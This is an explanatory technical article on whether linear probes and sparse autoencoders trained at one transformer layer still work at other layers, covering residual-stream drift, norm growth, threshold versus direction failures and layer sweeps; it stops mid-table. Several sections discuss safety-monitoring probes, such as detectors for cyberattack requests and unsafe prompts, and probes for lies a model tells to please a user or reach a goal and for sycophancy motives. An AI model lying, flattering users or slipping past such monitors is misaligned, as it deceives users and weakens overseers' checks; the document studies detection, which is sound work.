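# Applying probes and sparse autoencoders trained at one transformer layer to other layers

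## What does it mean to use a probe or sparse autoencoder at another layer?

Layer transfer means applying an interpretability tool trained on one layer of a language model to another layer, without changing the tool's weights. The tool can be a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A linear probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property of the text or of the model's behaviour from the model's internal activations. An SAE is a network that rewrites those activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually train either tool on a single layer. Applying it to another layer tests whether the model represents the same content in the same way at both layers.

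### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at each position into scores for the possible next tokens.

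A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Here x(l) is the vector at one token position when it reaches layer l, and f is everything layer l computes, including what attention brings in from other positions. x(l) is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its values at a given layer are that layer's activations.

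Vectors can only be added if they have the same length, so every layer's activations have the same number of dimensions, from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A probe with 4,096 weights trained at layer 10 will therefore run on layer 30 activations from the same model without an error, even if the number it returns is meaningless.

In the standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a single residual vector, but some recent models work differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) widened the residual stream into several parallel streams, which each layer reads from and writes to with learned weights. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four streams of 4,096 dimensions, and found that the most heavily used stream changes with depth. After the first layer, the streams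 had an average cosine of only about 0.40 with one another, so a probe fitted to one stream has no obvious matching stream a few layers later. Attention residuals, described in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), go further and replace the fixed sum with a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs.

### Linear probes

A linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

where x is an activation, w is a learned vector of weights and b is a learned constant. The dot product w·x measures how far the activation extends along the direction w. A score above some threshold counts as a detection.

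In an invented model with three dimensions, a probe for French text has w = (2, −1, 0), b = −2 and a threshold of zero. A French token with activation (2, 1, 3) scores 4 − 1 + 0 − 2 = 1, so the probe detects French. An English token with activation (1, 1, 3) scores 2 − 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, which is below the threshold. The third coordinate doesn't affect the score because its weight is zero.

Real probes differ from this mainly in size. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tests probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest one averages w·x over all the tokens of a prompt, adds b, maps the result to a value between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold. Every activation comes from one fixed layer near the middle of the model. The study informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini, although the probes that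 performed best in it were more complex than a linear probe.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE needs no labels. Its dictionary consists of latents, each with an encoder, which decides whether the latent is active, and a decoder direction, which the latent writes when it is. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the version that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 3 models. For latent i, with encoder weights e(i), offset c(i), threshold θ(i) and decoder direction d(i), it works as follows:

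1. Compute e(i)·x + c(i).
2. If the result exceeds θ(i), keep it as the latent's activation a(i). Otherwise set a(i) to zero.
3. Reconstruct the input as x̂ = a(1)d(1) + a(2)d(2) + … plus a constant vector.

Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the number of active latents. Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries hold between about 16,000 and a million latents, but the training targets allow only 10 to 150 to be active at once.

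An SAE can fail on a vector that has exactly the same direction as its training data but a different length. Suppose a toy SAE for three-dimensional activations has four latents, with decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). Each encoder equals its decoder direction, all constants are zero, and the thresholds are 1, 1, 1 and 2. The activation (3, 0.2, 0) gives encoder values of 3, 0.2, 0 and 1.8. Only the first passes its threshold, so the reconstruction is (3, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.04. Tripling the activation to (9, 0.6, 0) raises the fourth encoder value to 5.4, which passes its threshold, so the decoder also adds the fourth direction. The reconstruction becomes (12.24, 0, 4.32), which is a much worse fit even relative to the larger input.

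### Persistence and drift

The structure of the residual stream leads to two opposed expectations. The first is that what an early layer writes persists, since layers only add to the stream and each addition is still a term in the sum at every later layer. A tool that detects it at an early layer should therefore also detect it at later ones. Elhage and colleagues argued that information, once added, stays in its subspace unless another layer actively deletes it. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on all layers at once. They likewise expected a latent to switch on at a token and stay on in the layers above, but for a single token they more often found latents active at only one layer.

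The other expectation is basis drift (known as representational drift in work on next-token readouts), where the directions that represent the same content change between layers. Addition allows this too, because a layer can cancel what is already there by adding its negative. To move content from direction u to direction v, the layer adds −u + v. The toy probe shows how each possibility would affect the score.

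| Effect of the later layers | French token | English token | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | 1 and −1 |
| Add (0, 0, 4) to both: persistence | (2, 1, 7) | (1, 1, 7) | 1 and −1 |
| Add (−1, 0, 0) to the French token: overwriting | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | −1 and −1 |
| Add (−1, 0, 1) to the French token: rotation | (1, 1, 4) | (1, 1, 3) | −1 and −1 |
| Triple both vectors: rescaling | (6, 3, 9) | (3, 3, 9) | 7 and 1 |

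Overwriting and rotation produce the same two scores here, but only overwriting destroys the information. After the rotation, the tokens still differ in their third coordinate, so a new probe trained at the later layer would separate them. After rescaling, the French token still scores higher than the English one, and only the threshold is wrong, since the probe now classifies both tokens as French.

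Elhage and colleagues saw hints that overwriting happens in real models. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, as they would if the neuron read a piece of information and wrote its negative. They suggested that these neurons perform "memory management", freeing space in a crowded stream. They noted that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions.

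The residual stream's additive structure does not guarantee that a feature's direction persists across layers. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note by John Hewitt, explains that if a vector v is added to the stream at one layer, the stream at later layers is not the original plus v, because every layer in between computes a different update from a different input. The stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, but each output depends nonlinearly on the ones before it. Hewitt accepts that additive methods often work, but wants them justified by their results rather than by the architecture. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 models and found that their directions rotate substantially as the concepts form.

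### Growth of activation norms

Rescaling is the best documented of these changes. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) measured the norm, or length, of the stream's vectors in a range of models. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. In most of the models, the norm grew exponentially over long stretches of layers, though in some from the research group EleutherAI it fell over some layers. Newer models vary as much. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, the norm rose 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base.

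The model's own layers are largely insulated from this growth. In the common "pre-norm" design, a layer first normalises the stream, dividing each vector by a measure of its size and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. The update is then

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(Norm(x(l)))

where F is the layer's attention and MLP computation. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) puts it, the result depends on the direction of the stream "far more than on its scale". A probe or SAE that takes the raw vector has no such protection unless its user adds a normalisation step. McDougall and colleagues did normalise during training, with one fixed factor per layer, since raw norms can differ by orders of magnitude. They then folded that factor into the finished weights, so each released SAE is calibrated to the scale of its own layer.

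Normalisation may also explain why the residual stream grows. A layer that reads the normalised stream doesn't receive the exact size of earlier content, which makes it hard to delete that content by cancelling it. Heimersheim and Turner favoured the explanation that models instead overshadow old content by writing new content at a larger scale. An early direction would then remain in the stream but make up a shrinking share of it. This explanation fits their measurements, including the finding that attention and MLP outputs both grow along with the stream, but they presented it as a guess about why the growth is useful.

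The residual stream's norm also affects how much each update rotates it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that an update of a given size can turn a short vector much more than a long one. If updates stayed the same size while the stream grew, drift would slow with depth. In GPT2-XL the updates grow too, so the growth in norm alone does not predict the rate of drift.

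The gains in the normalisation step also grow and rotate from layer to layer, as *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) found in 16 language models. In LLaMA-2 7B, the vector of gains before the MLP rotates through about 143 degrees, and roughly 1% of the coordinates account for almost all of that rotation. This is evidence about how layers read the stream, but it does not show that the content in the stream has moved.

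### The transfer matrix

The standard way to record layer transfer is a transfer matrix, with one row for each layer a tool was trained on and one column for each layer it was tested on. The invented example below gives AUROC scores for four probes trained to detect the same property. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

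| Trained at | Tested at 8 | Tested at 16 | Tested at 24 | Tested at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | **0.80** | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Layer 16 | 0.76 | **0.92** | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Layer 24 | 0.62 | 0.90 | **0.95** | 0.78 |
| Layer 32 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.90 | **0.93** |

The bold diagonal shows native performance, which is each probe's score at the layer where it was trained. Each row shows how one probe performs across layers. The layer-16 probe loses little at layer 24 and much more at layer 32. Layers 16 and 24 form a layer block, a run of layers within which probes transfer well in both directions.

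Comparing scores within a column, where every probe is tested at the same layer, shows how much of a drop comes from using another layer's weights. The layer-16 probe drops from 0.92 at its own layer to 0.76 at layer 8, but a probe trained at layer 8 reaches only 0.80 there. So 0.12 of the 0.16 drop occurs because the property is harder for any linear probe to read at layer 8, and only 0.04 comes from using the wrong layer's weights. A study that reports rows without the diagonal, which holds each probe's score at its own training layer, cannot separate these two effects.

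The matrix need not be symmetric. In the example, the layer-32 probe scores 0.90 at layer 24, while the layer-24 probe scores 0.78 at layer 32. The direction cosine, which is the cosine of the angle between the two probes' weight vectors, is the same in both orders, so it cannot explain the gap by itself. The activations at the two layers must also differ in a way that lowers one probe's score more than the other's.

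Published matrices follow the same layout with different scores. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports the correlation between a probe's predictions and held-out measures of a model's preferences. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) used readouts that predict the next token. They recorded how much each readout's error rose compared with its error on the layer it was trained on, so every diagonal cell is zero. Their matrix for Pythia 12B was asymmetric. They found that a few dimensions with extreme values appear early in the network, and that transferring a readout from a layer with those dimensions to one without them raised the error more than transferring in the other direction.

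### Why layer transfer matters

The most practical reason to reuse a dictionary across layers, at least for SAEs, is to save compute and storage. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to build the Gemma Scope 2 suite, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models and the parts within each layer. If one SAE served a block of ten layers, most of that work would be unnecessary. Linear probes need little compute by comparison, and the model has already computed the activations they use.

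For probes, the harder problem is choosing which layer to monitor. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) swept all layers eight times, holding out a different group of prompts each time. The chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in one Llama model and from 27 to 45 in one Qwen model. This spread may mean only that many layers do about equally well with their own probes. The sweep does not show whether a probe trained at layer 12 would work at layer 23.

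Layer transfer also bears on what researchers mean by a "feature". When McDougall and colleagues combined SAEs from several layers into one starting dictionary, they found latents from different layers that represented more or less the same concept. They removed duplicates by comparing each earlier latent's decoder direction with the encoders of later ones. This procedure treats two latents as one feature when their directions match across layers. If a concept's direction drifts between layers, the procedure will miss some duplicates, and a model's "French feature" may be a series of directions, each valid over a limited range of layers.

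## What decides whether a probe still works when the layer changes?

A two-class probe works at a new layer if its scores still separate the classes and its threshold still falls between the two groups of scores. If only the threshold is misplaced, changing that one number fixes the probe, but if the scores no longer separate the classes, the probe needs new weights.

### The transfer formula

Suppose we apply a probe with weights w at some test layer. At that layer, let δ be the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how the coordinates vary, alone and together, among examples of the same class. If the two classes have different covariances, Σ is their average.

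The mean scores of the two classes are then w·δ apart, and the scores within a class have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). Dividing the first by the second gives the separation

d′ = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

This quantity, pronounced "d-prime", is the gap between the two classes' mean scores, measured in standard deviations. The probe's constant b does not affect it because b adds the same amount to every score.

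The weights that maximise d′ at the test layer are w* = Σ⁻¹δ, a result that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. They favour directions in which the classes differ and give less weight to directions in which examples of one class vary a lot. The d′ of this best probe is D = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), and no linear probe at that layer can exceed it. Since Σw* = δ, the numerator w·δ equals wᵀΣw*, and the separation of the transferred probe becomes

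d′ = D × wᵀΣw* / (√(wᵀΣw) √(w*ᵀΣw*))

The fraction is the covariance-weighted cosine, or Mahalanobis cosine, between the two probes. Unlike an ordinary cosine, it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. It is also the correlation between the two probes' scores among examples of the same class. So the separation after transfer equals the separability of the classes at the test layer multiplied by the Mahalanobis cosine between the old probe and the best probe there. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) derive the same identity from textbook results in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*.

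Converting d′ into familiar scores takes one more assumption, which is that the scores within each class follow a normal distribution. A random positive score minus a random negative score then has mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw. The chance that this difference is above zero is

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If the classes are also equally common and their scores equally spread out, the best threshold lies halfway between the two means, and

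best accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

The normality assumption applies only to the scores. Each score is a sum over thousands of coordinates, so scores tend to be roughly normally distributed even when individual coordinates aren't. Ying and colleagues found that the assumption roughly held in three language models. Skewness, a measure of asymmetry, was within ±0.5 in 73% of their cases.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give the same accuracy formula for a simpler probe, whose weights are the difference between the class means. They trained it to tell red squares from red circles, then tested it on blue shapes. They centred the blue examples before scoring them, which has the same effect as refitting the threshold, so their formula covers only the loss of separation.

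### A worked example

Suppose the best probe at the test layer has D = 3. Its AUROC is Φ(2.12) = 0.98 and its accuracy is Φ(1.5) = 0.93. If a probe from another layer has a weighted cosine of 0.5 with the best probe, its d′ is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Its AUROC is then Φ(1.06) = 0.86, and its accuracy is at most Φ(0.75) = 0.77.

Now suppose every score also rises by 1.5 standard deviations while the threshold stays where it was. The average positive example is then 2.25 standard deviations above the threshold, and the average negative example is 0.75 above it. The probe detects 99% of the positives but classifies only 23% of the negatives correctly, so accuracy falls to 0.61. AUROC stays at 0.86, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged.

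How much a given weighted cosine costs depends on D:

| Weighted cosine | AUROC if D = 3 | Best accuracy if D = 3 | AUROC if D = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When a property is very easy to detect, the best direction can rotate a lot between layers before AUROC drops noticeably. Similar scores across a row of a transfer matrix are therefore weak evidence that the direction has stayed the same, particularly when all the scores are close to 1.

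The formula can also be used to calculate the weighted cosine from AUROC, if the native probe is close to the best one. In the invented transfer matrix above, the layer-32 probe had an AUROC of 0.90 at layer 24, where the native probe had 0.95. These correspond to d′ values of 1.81 and 2.33, and their ratio gives a weighted cosine of 0.78. In the other direction, the layer-24 probe had an AUROC of 0.78 at layer 32, where the native probe had 0.93, which gives a weighted cosine of 0.52. The weighted cosine differs between the two directions because each test layer has its own covariance, and this is enough to make transfer asymmetric.

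### Threshold failure and direction failure

For two layers of one model, the residual stream makes it possible to trace where a loss comes from. Let u be the sum of everything that the layers between the training layer a and a later test layer b add to the stream. Then

w·x(b) = w·x(a) + w·u

Anything those layers write perpendicular to w doesn't change the score. The average of w·u shifts both classes' scores by the same amount. If w·u differs on average between the classes, the gap between their average scores widens or narrows. Variation in w·u within a class usually adds noise, but it can also cancel existing noise.

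The next table shows the possible failures for a probe with D = 3. At the layer it was trained on, negative examples score 1 on average and positive examples score 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 2.5. In the last three rows, the midpoint between the two class averages stays at 2.5.

| Change at the test layer | AUROC | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, new threshold | Accuracy, retrained probe |
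|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Moved mean: all scores rise by 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Changed scale: all scores triple | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Changed angle: the weighted cosine falls to 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| New noise along w: the spread of scores doubles | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 to 0.93 |
| Lost information: the class difference halves | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

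Refitting only the threshold fully corrects for a moved mean and a changed scale. It doesn't help with the other three, which all produce the same AUROC and can only be told apart by training a new probe at the test layer. Retraining restores the score when the angle has changed but not when information has been lost, as with rotation and overwriting in the earlier toy example.

New noise falls between these two cases. If it comes from a direction mostly unrelated to the class difference, a retrained probe can give that direction less weight and recover most of the lost performance. If it lies along the class difference, retraining doesn't help. New noise is the failure to expect if models overshadow old content, as Heimersheim and Turner suggested, because the old gap w·δ would remain while the spread of scores grew.

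*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) makes the same distinction between threshold and direction for probes moved from one set of images to another, and calls confusing the two "the most common error in this literature". The usual remedy is to standardise the scores, but this has an effect only if each set of scores is standardised with its own mean and standard deviation. An early version of the paper's code used the same mean and standard deviation for the scores and the threshold, which left every decision unchanged.

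### How often the threshold is at fault

Activation norms grow from layer to layer, which can change the scale of a probe's scores. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the residual stream at five layers each of GPT-J, Llama and Pythia, and found that its mean norm grew by factors of 3.1, 8.8 and 3.7. In Qwen3-8B-Base, *Intrinsic Structure* measured growth that works out to about 33% per layer. At that rate, activations triple in four layers. If a probe's scores grow with them, its threshold is soon far too low. Subtracting each layer's mean activation first would remove most of the problem for balanced classes, because their scores would then fall on either side of zero and growth would push them further apart.

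The best measurements of threshold failure come from probes trained on one kind of text or image and tested on another at the same layer. The same formula applies when the layer changes, because it doesn't depend on why the test activations differ, but the failures may be larger or smaller.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to distinguish three motives for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user against the facts. In the training data, a system prompt gave the model a persona with one of the motives, while the test scenarios had no persona and induced the motive through the situation. Without adjustment, the layer-22 probe was right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for chance, and accuracy at the other layers was close to chance. The persona prompt had shifted all the activations by a constant that carried no information about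 the motive. After the researchers standardised each set using its own mean and standard deviation, accuracy at layer 22 rose to 82%.

New probes trained on the persona-free scenarios reached 100% at that layer, so part of the loss came from the original probes' directions. The split between direction and threshold errors is rough, because there were only 60 scenarios for the three motives and because dividing every coordinate by its own spread changes the relative weights as well as the threshold.

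Regression probes, which predict a quantity, can fail in a similar way. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) trained probes to read physical quantities from a video-generating model and tested them on a different scene. It measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. R² was negative in 26 of 57 tests, yet the median correlation between predictions and true values was 0.90. Most of the predictions were in nearly the right order but on the wrong scale, and a gain and an offset would correct that. Those probes read only a region of interest in the video. Probes that read the whole video had a median correlation of 0.33, so their direction had failed too, a difference that R² alone would not have shown.

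A probe's best threshold can shift across almost the whole range from 0 to 1 when the style of the text changes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that estimate the probability that a medical answer is correct. For Llama-3-8B, the best threshold was 0.64 for textbook language, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text.

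The wrong calibration text can cause a bad threshold even when a probe has not been transferred. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes for unsafe prompts from one language model to another and set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on harmless prompts from a different dataset. On the actual test prompts, the false-alarm rate was 31%. Native probes, which were used on the model they were trained on, had a rate of 27%, so most of the error came from the choice of calibration text. When they calibrated on harmless prompts of the right kind, the rate was close to 5% for every probe. The remaining differences were in detection, where the best transferred probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts and native ones caught 86%. Recalibrating this way is easy because setting a false-alarm rate requires no unsafe examples.

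Correcting the threshold should be easy when a probe moves to another layer. The same texts pass through every layer, so the proportion of positive examples stays the same, and standardising the scores at each layer needs no labels. A study of layer transfer that reports accuracy at the old threshold without standardising the scores mixes errors from the threshold with errors from the probe's direction. AUROC measures only the direction, and so does a correlation, which *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports. In an SAE, the threshold of every latent can also be wrong at the new layer.

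### Why the plain cosine can mislead

Many studies compare probes from different layers by the plain cosine between their weight vectors. This treats all dimensions alike, no matter how much the activations vary along them. For example, suppose that in two dimensions the class difference is (3, 0), the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the two coordinates vary independently. The best probe then points along (1, 0).

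| Standard deviation of the second coordinate | Transferred weights | Plain cosine | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 10 | (1, 0.3) | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

The plain cosine ranks the two cases in the wrong order. In the first row, the transferred probe puts most of its weight on a coordinate that barely changes, so this weight has little effect on the scores. In the second, a small misplaced weight adds a lot of noise.

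The first pattern occurs in real models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared base models with models trained from them, at the same layer. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of the base models' probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the available class separation, more than the 82 to 86% expected from the rotation alone, probably because the direction rotated partly into dimensions in which the prompts barely vary.

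Alpman and Altun report a more extreme case. Their models had different widths, so they first used 600 unlabelled sentences to fit a rotation from one model's activations to the other's. On a task built from mathematics problems, the rotated probe had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the native probe, but its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.79 for the native probe.

They also show that a low plain cosine may reflect only noisy training. They split the training data in half, fitted a probe to each half in the same model, and compared the two probes. The cosine between them was below 0.2 when the recipe relied mainly on the inverse covariance, as Fisher's does, and between 0.78 and 0.97 when it used only the difference between class means. A cosine of 0.2 between probes from two layers is therefore evidence of basis drift only if two probes trained separately at the same layer agree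 much better than that.

The instability comes from the inverse covariance, Σ⁻¹, which puts large weights on directions with little variance. These directions are the hardest to estimate from a limited sample, and in Alpman and Altun's models they also matched less well from one model to another. On questions about truthfulness, a probe halfway between the two recipes had an AUROC of 0.93 in its own model and 0.74 in others, compared with 0.87 and 0.82 for the difference-of-means probe. If low-variance directions also change faster between layers, the probe that performs best at its own layer could be a poor choice for other layers.

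Another weakness of the plain cosine is that it depends on the coordinate system. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) stretched the internal coordinates of image classifiers and adjusted the rest of each network so that it computed exactly the same function. The cosines between representations still changed, and more stretching distorted them more. The weighted cosine stays the same because the covariance changes with the coordinates and cancels the effect. Normalisation steps in transformers rule out many such changes of coordinates, so the distortion may be smaller there.

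### Testing the weighted cosine on truthfulness probes

The most thorough test of the weighted cosine comes from work on lie detection. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models have one internal direction for truth or many. They trained probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B on true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They added datasets in which the model lied to please a user or reach a goal, and one in which it was instructed to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. They then tested each probe on the datasets used to train the others.

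Probes trained on the five basic kinds of truth transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on lies told to please a user. The probe trained on the inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on the basic kinds, which means its weighted cosine with the native probes was negative and it ranked truth and falsehood the wrong way round. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the information was present and one set of weights could extract it. The transfer failures were therefore direction failures. The hypothesis in the title is that directions of every degree of generality coexist, from ones that mark every kind of falsehood to ones that mark only one kind.

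Across all pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Most plain cosines were close to zero, both when the probe transferred almost perfectly, as from definitions to empirical facts (AUROC 0.99), and when it transferred poorly, as from lies told to please a user to definitions (0.60). The activations had 8,192 dimensions but effectively varied in fewer than 200 of them, so differences in the remaining dimensions dominated the plain cosine without affecting the probes' scores.

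The study tested transfer between domains, not between layers. In the follow-up that contains the proofs, Ying and colleagues repeated the analysis at layers 20, 50 and 65, but trained and tested each probe at the same layer. The fit stayed above 0.93 across layers, two smaller models and two other subject areas, while the plain cosine fell as low as 0.06.

Both papers weighted the cosine by the full covariance of the test domain, which includes the difference between the classes, rather than the within-class covariance in the formula above. In the worked example with D = 3, this raises the weighted cosine from 0.5 to 0.72. The full-covariance cosine has a nearly linear relation to AUROC. The within-class cosine equals d′/D, and its relation to AUROC is S-shaped and also depends on D. Using it lowered the linear fit in the follow-up to 0.83. Ignoring correlations between coordinates reduced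 the fit much more, to 0.44 in the main experiment, where only each coordinate's own variance was used. Standardising the coordinates before taking a cosine is therefore a poor substitute for weighting by the covariance.

Part of the 0.98 follows from the definition of the full-covariance cosine, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test domain. If the native probe separates its classes almost perfectly, its scores are close to the true labels, so the cosine is close to the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. That correlation already measures how well the probe transfers. The follow-up's limiting formula for the cosine, d′/√(4 + d′²), has no term for the native probe. The calculation isn't circular, because the AUROC came from different examples, but it needs labelled data from the test domain.

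The follow-up's values for D also look too high. They were above 20 for every dataset, which would make errors practically impossible. An AUROC of 0.95 on new examples corresponds to a D of only 2.3. The researchers computed D on the same examples they used to find the best direction, and for Llama-3.3-70B there were fewer examples than dimensions, which inflates the result. When applying the formula to layers, it is better to calculate D from the native probe's AUROC on held-out examples, as in the conversion of the transfer matrix above.

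## What do curves of probe accuracy across depth show?

In a layer sweep, researchers train a separate probe at every layer of a model and plot the scores against depth. These scores are the diagonal of a transfer matrix. They show how well a linear probe can detect a property at each layer, which limits how well a transferred probe can perform there.

### Early sweeps

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained probes at layers throughout several image classifiers. In one of them, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate in naming the object in a picture fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

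This improvement comes from the information becoming easier for a linear classifier to use. As they pointed out, it can't come from new information, because each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's and so can lose information about the picture but never gain any. In a transformer, the same argument holds for all token positions taken together but not for a single position, because attention can bring in information from other tokens. A rising curve at one position may therefore reflect either new information or information that has become easier to use.

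A steady rise in probe accuracy is unsurprising in a network trained to classify objects, because its final layer is a linear classifier for them. Language models are trained to predict tokens, so there is no particular reason to expect probes for other properties to be most accurate at the final layer.

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that in BERT, an early transformer from Google, parts of speech became readable first, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe could use one layer and all the layers below it, unlike in a strict layer sweep, because information about a phrase may lie in several layers and BERT may discard some of it higher up. Scores from such probes mostly rise or level off with depth, so they can't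 reveal a decline in single-layer accuracy at later layers. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) covered 17 tasks and found that the middle layers of transformers gave the most broadly useful features.

### Recent sweeps

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained more than 144,000 probes on vision and language models. For nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, they averaged accuracy over 24 text classification tasks. The best place to probe was 50 to 70% of the way through the model. The middle had little advantage in the residual stream itself, where accuracy at 60% depth ranged from 1.1 points below the final layer's to 1.3 points above it. Probes on the normalised vector that enters the MLP at the same depth were 2.0 to 3.5 points more accurate than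 probes on the final residual stream. This may be because the researchers averaged the vectors over all the tokens of a text, and without normalisation the longest vectors dominate the average.

Their experiments on vision models also help explain the steady rise in Alain and Bengio's curves. When the test images differed a lot from the pretraining data, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on the new images, accuracy rose through the last layer.

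*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared two properties of words in six languages and 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1. Linear probes for inflection, such as past tense or plural, mostly scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer. Probes for the lemma, a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), started at 0.8 to 1.0 and declined with depth. Their scores fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large and fell less in Pythia-6.9B.

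The paper concludes that later layers encode lemmas nonlinearly, because small neural networks used as probes lost less accuracy with depth than linear probes did. Its comparison across languages is evidence against this, since linear probes outperformed these networks on lemmas by 0.2 to 0.5 in every model family. The networks were a weak test of nonlinear encoding because they had only 64 hidden units to distinguish thousands of lemmas. In either case, linear probes became less accurate with depth.

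In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026), small transformers learned to predict the last symbol of a sentence from the rest. The sentences came from an artificial grammar, which builds each one from a root symbol through three levels of rules. The true value of every hidden symbol is therefore known, whereas for natural text nobody knows exactly which intermediate variables a model should compute.

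In models with 6 and 12 layers, probes could read the most abstract hidden symbol tested from about the middle layer onwards. Probes for the last symbol of the sentence kept improving through the second half of the layers. Earlier in training, when the models relied only on neighbouring symbols, accuracy for the last symbol levelled off after a few layers. The same architecture can therefore produce different curves, depending on what the model has learned. Parley did not examine which directions carried the hidden symbols.

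### Common shapes

A single model can show several kinds of curve. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) played recorded speech to Gemma-4-12B, which has 48 layers and no separate speech encoder. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) probed Qwen3-1.7B just before it answered factual questions. The table also includes results from *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) on factual correctness in six models.

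| Shape | Property | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
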